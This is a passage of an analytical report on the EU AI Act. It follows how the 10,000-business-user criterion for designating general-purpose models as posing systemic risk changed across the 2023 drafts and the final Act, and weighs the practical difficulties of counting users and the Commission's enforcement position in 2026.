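The trigger was open to challenge because the annex defined systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The provider of Model B could have argued that its model had no such capabilities and so could not pose a systemic risk, however many businesses used it. The Commission would have had trouble answering that argument without rewriting the definition.

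The October tier for systems used at scale was gone. The annex gave providers of general-purpose systems duties only in connection with high-risk uses. The figure of 10,000 had moved from systems to models, without its square brackets or the words "(i.e. developers)", and the figure of 45 million end users had disappeared. These changes met Google's request to drop the tier, but not its objection to user thresholds. The covering note does not explain the move from systems to models. It says only that the text merges the positions of Parliament and the Council and takes account of recent feedback from the member states.

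It isn't certain who put the user threshold into the annex. A later version with the same title, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, dated 6 December 2023, marks its changes against a "Commission compromise proposal", which suggests that the Commission drafted the text and the presidency passed it on. The ambassadors were due to discuss the presidency's compromise on 1 December, with France, Germany and Italy still opposed, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. By 6 December, the drafters had cut the compute threshold to 10^25 and taken reach out of the automatic triggers.

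## December 2023: the agreed text, and whether the user criterion can be applied

Negotiators went into the last trilogue, on 6 December, with a new draft of the rules on general-purpose models. Under the presidency's text of 28 November, 10,000 business users would have been enough to put a model in the systemic-risk class. Under Article A(1) of the new draft, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, a model would be in that class only if it had high-impact capabilities or if the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, decided that it belonged there. Article A(2) presumed high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the November figure and near the top of the 10^21 to 10^26 range that Kutterer reports.

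The drafters had deleted the point on reach without updating the cross-references to it. Article A(1)(b) let the AI Office bring in a model with "capabilities or impact equivalent to those of points a) and b)". But point (b) was now the AI Office's decision, so the clause referred to itself. It makes sense only with the November numbering, where point (a) was capabilities and point (b) was reach. Article B(1) likewise still required a provider to notify the Commission when its model met "points (a) or (b)", so the provider would have had to notify the Commission of a decision by the Commission's own AI Office.

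These slips help to explain an odd phrase in the final Act. Article 51(1)(b) covers models with capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those in point (a), yet point (a) mentions only capabilities. "Impact" probably referred to the market impact in the deleted point. If so, the legislators removed reach from the automatic classification but kept, deliberately or by oversight, the words that let the Commission act on reach.

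The draft was also inconsistent about who designates a model. Article A gave the decision to the AI Office, while Article B(4) gave it to the Commission. The final Act gives it only to the Commission. In both texts, the procedure can start within the Commission or with a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Neither text gives member states or rival companies a formal role in starting it.

The figure of 10,000 had moved to Annex YY, the list of designation criteria that became Annex XIII. An unclosed square bracket preceded it, so the number was probably still provisional. The next entry, "registered end-users", had no figure, although the presidency had suggested 45 million in October.

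News of the change came out the next day. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) quotes a Euractiv report that only the compute threshold would classify models automatically, while the number of business users would be one criterion for the AI Office's decisions. On 7 December the presidency circulated another version, which Kutterer analysed from a leaked copy.

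| | 6 December draft | 7 December draft, as Kutterer describes it | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute presumption | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 business users | Designation criterion, after an unclosed bracket | Designation criterion | Designation criterion, Annex XIII(f) |
| End users | Listed without a figure | Listed, threshold undefined | Listed without a figure, Annex XIII(g) |
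| Who designates | AI Office or Commission | AI Office | Commission |
| Reach and negative effects in the definition of systemic risk | Joined by "and" | Joined by "and" | Joined by "or" |

In the 6 December draft and the final Act, the Commission "shall" take the criteria into account, including the number of users, so it can't ignore a model's reach once it is considering a designation. Kutterer instead writes that the Commission "may" consider the number of users.

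### From "and" to "or"

The user figure did not change between 6 December and the final Act, but the definition of systemic risk did. Both December drafts required a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, to have a significant impact on the internal market "due to its reach", *and* to have actual or foreseeable negative effects on, for example, public health, safety or fundamental rights. In Article 3(65) of the final Act, the significant impact can be due to the models' reach *or* to such negative effects.

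The final wording makes reach less necessary in some cases and more useful in others. Suppose that only 40 laboratories use a model that could help one of them make a dangerous pathogen. Under the December wording, its provider could have argued that the model had too little reach to pose a systemic risk. Under the final wording, the possible harm is enough to show a significant impact. Now suppose that 30,000 firms use another model and nobody has identified any harm from it. It would have failed the December test, but under the final wording its reach could be enough to show a significant impact.

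The final definition kept the condition that had made the November trigger open to challenge: the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Kutterer asks whether this condition excludes risks already known from smaller models, even if they later become systemic. She points out that most of the risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4 had already appeared in its smaller predecessors. On a strict reading, the condition could exclude bias and disinformation, which are among the harms that depend most on how many people use a model. Röttger and colleagues cite the definition as support for using reach but do not discuss the condition.

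The European Commission has not resolved this either. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission accepts that a provider can show that its model poses no systemic risk by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. If the same reasoning applied to designations, no number of users could justify one. But the Commission also says that it may designate a model even after accepting such arguments, and that a designation can rest on "an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities".

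A designation based on reach alone could therefore be challenged on the same grounds. The Commission could more easily defend designating a widely used model whose capabilities were close to those of the leading models.

### What the Joint Research Centre study would count

The most detailed work on measuring reach is the 2025 study by Röttger and colleagues. It came from a pool of outside experts that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, ran from September 2024 to June 2025. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

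The study defines reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly, by giving it input and getting a response. Reading an AI-written article or having a spam filter sort one's email doesn't count. If indirect exposure counted, the major models would reach almost every internet user, and the measure would be useless.

Every organisation that gives enough people access to models would report its user numbers each month. For a chatbot or similar product, it would count the registered users who sent a given model more than a minimum number of requests, and use IP addresses to count people without accounts. For an API, it would count the customers who sent more than the minimum. The authority would then add up the reported numbers for each model.

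Suppose a developer reports 1.8 million registered chatbot users and 300,000 IP addresses, and a cloud company reports 6,000 API customers. One of those customers runs an app on the model and reports 900,000 users of its own. The total is 3,006,000. If the authority had relied on the API customer count alone, it would have counted the whole app as one user.

Röttger and colleagues considered cheaper methods and rejected them. A model's downloads, GitHub stars and press coverage are public, but they don't show how many people used the model in a given month or how many of those users were in the EU. Surveys would be expensive to repeat, and most people don't know which model their chatbot uses.

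The study sets no thresholds and suggests collecting reports for several months before choosing them. It suggests that the minimum number of requests should be more than one but not very high. According to the study, organisations would probably have to report once they have some thousands of users, which would bring in hundreds of organisations, and reach might count as a risk factor only when a model has millions of users. These are guesses, because little information about user numbers is public, especially for the EU.

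They also expect double counting to have a negligible effect, but give no data. That is convincing for API customers, who make up 0.2% of the total in the example. It is less convincing for people who use the same model in two products, since nobody knows how many there are. The study leaves out individuals who run a model on their own computers, and it does not consider whether a model is used somewhere critical, such as a hospital, or whether the Act allows the Commission to require such reports.

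The larger problem is that the study counts people who use a model, not businesses that have access to one. If 10,000 firms each have 20 employees using a model, it has 200,000 users. That is far fewer than the millions discussed in the study, but the 10,000 firms are enough for the presumption. The method would help the Commission assess reach in general and comes fairly close to the end-user count in point (g), but it can't establish whether a model has reached 10,000 registered business users.

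It is also unclear how much designating a model for its reach would achieve. Röttger and colleagues checked the third draft of the code of practice, which sets out how providers can meet their duties, and found that its four main types of systemic risk all came from advanced capabilities. Some duties, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, do nothing about political bias. But the researchers thought most of the duties were general enough to help, since a provider's risk report could include tests for bias.

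### Counting registered business users

The user criterion is hardest to apply to a model that anyone can download without registering. The Commission's guidelines treat uploading it to a public repository as placing it on the market, but there are no registered businesses to count. The number of downloads is a poor substitute, because one firm may download a model 50 times while another downloads it once and runs it for 5,000 employees.

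Other firms use downloadable models through hosting companies such as Replicate, which do have customer accounts. But the guidelines treat the developer as the model's provider even if it uploads the model to someone else's repository. The developer would then have the legal duties, but the hosting company would have the customer list. Röttger and colleagues avoid the problem by using "provider" for anyone who gives people access to a model, but the Act defines the word differently.

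A developer could ask firms to identify themselves before downloading a model. The Commission accepts user verification as a reasonable safety measure for open-source models. But each firm that registered would count towards the 10,000, which gives the developer a reason not to ask.

Cloud resale raises a different problem, because businesses can be missed or counted twice. Amazon's Bedrock service, for instance, offers Anthropic's model Claude. Suppose that 6,000 EU businesses have accounts with a model's developer, 7,000 have access through a cloud company, and 4,000 of these businesses are on both lists. Counting only the developer's accounts gives 6,000, and adding the two lists gives 13,000. The number of different businesses is 9,000, so the presumption would not apply.

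The cloud customers should probably count, because point (f) depends on whether the model "has been made available" to a business, not on who made it available. A model's effect on the market is also much the same whichever company sells access to it. But someone would have to compare the two companies' customer lists, perhaps by VAT number, to avoid counting the same business twice.

Accounts also have to be matched to businesses. Röttger and colleagues advise against counting API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software, because one customer can create many. A bank with 200 accounts in different departments should likewise count once. Corporate groups are harder to count. If 900 retail groups each have one subsidiary in each of 12 member states, and every subsidiary has an account, the total is 10,800 if each subsidiary is a separate business user and 900 if it is not.

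The words "made available to" are a problem even when the customer list is perfect. Suppose a company with 30,000 EU business accounts adds a small new model to its product's menu. All 30,000 businesses have access from the first day, even if only 200 ever select the model. Every model the company released to all its customers would meet the presumption immediately, which shows the company's success but very little about the particular model. Counting use would separate popular models from ignored ones, but the legislators wrote the criterion in terms of availability.

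The total also depends on what counts as one model. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so customers of successive versions are counted together. When another company modifies the model, the Commission generally treats that company as the provider of the modified version only if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. If the company used less and sold the result to 4,000 firms, those firms would presumably still count as users of the original model.

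The Commission can still apply the criterion when the answer is obvious. If a developer has 60,000 EU business customers of its own, none of these disputes is likely to bring the total below 10,000. Near the threshold, the result depends on definitions that neither the Act nor the guidelines provide. The missing definitions would have been a serious defect in the November draft, where exceeding the threshold created legal duties. They matter less in the final Act, because the Commission can set the presumption aside and argue from other evidence that a model has a high impact on the market, but the count is still a poor measure for comparing models.

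### The position in December 2026

The July 2025 guidelines include an annex on estimating training compute, and a provider that notifies the Commission must report its estimate to two significant figures. They give no similar help with counting business users. The part on designation refers to the criteria in Annex XIII, including point (f), without explaining any of them. The Commission also confirms there that reaching 10,000 business users does not oblige a provider to notify it.

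The Commission would therefore have to ask for the numbers. It has had the power to demand documents and information from model providers since 2 August 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. It is untested whether that power covers customer numbers before a designation.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the user criterion unchanged. The Commission can change the figure of 10,000 by delegated act. This power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. There is no sign that the Commission has used it.

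The Commission also does not appear to have designated any model under the AI Act because of its reach. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, it designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* classes the chatbot as a "Very Large Online Search Engine". That designation applies to the service and not to the models behind it. User numbers are also much easier to apply under that law, because they are based on how many people use a service each month, and platforms and search engines must publish the figures.

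The negotiators of 2023 had foreseen some overlap with the Digital Services Act, which already requires very large platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks. The 6 December draft proposed a recital for models embedded in these services. Their providers would have been presumed to meet the corresponding duties in the AI Act unless significant risks emerged that the Digital Services Act did not cover. The Omnibus has since made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising AI systems that form part of such services, so wide use of a chatbot can now affect who enforces the AI Act against it.

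The Commission has limited capacity to pursue reach as well as capabilities. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the enforcement powers began. The first test of those powers concerned lab incidents rather than reach, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Röttger and colleagues had warned that monitoring both reach and capabilities could strain the regulator, because it would need experts on social effects such as bias as well as on security.

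The criterion matters most for models that many businesses can use but that took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Kutterer expected such models to become more important because a smaller model trained on more and better data can outperform a larger one. She also predicted that any compute threshold would become less useful over time.
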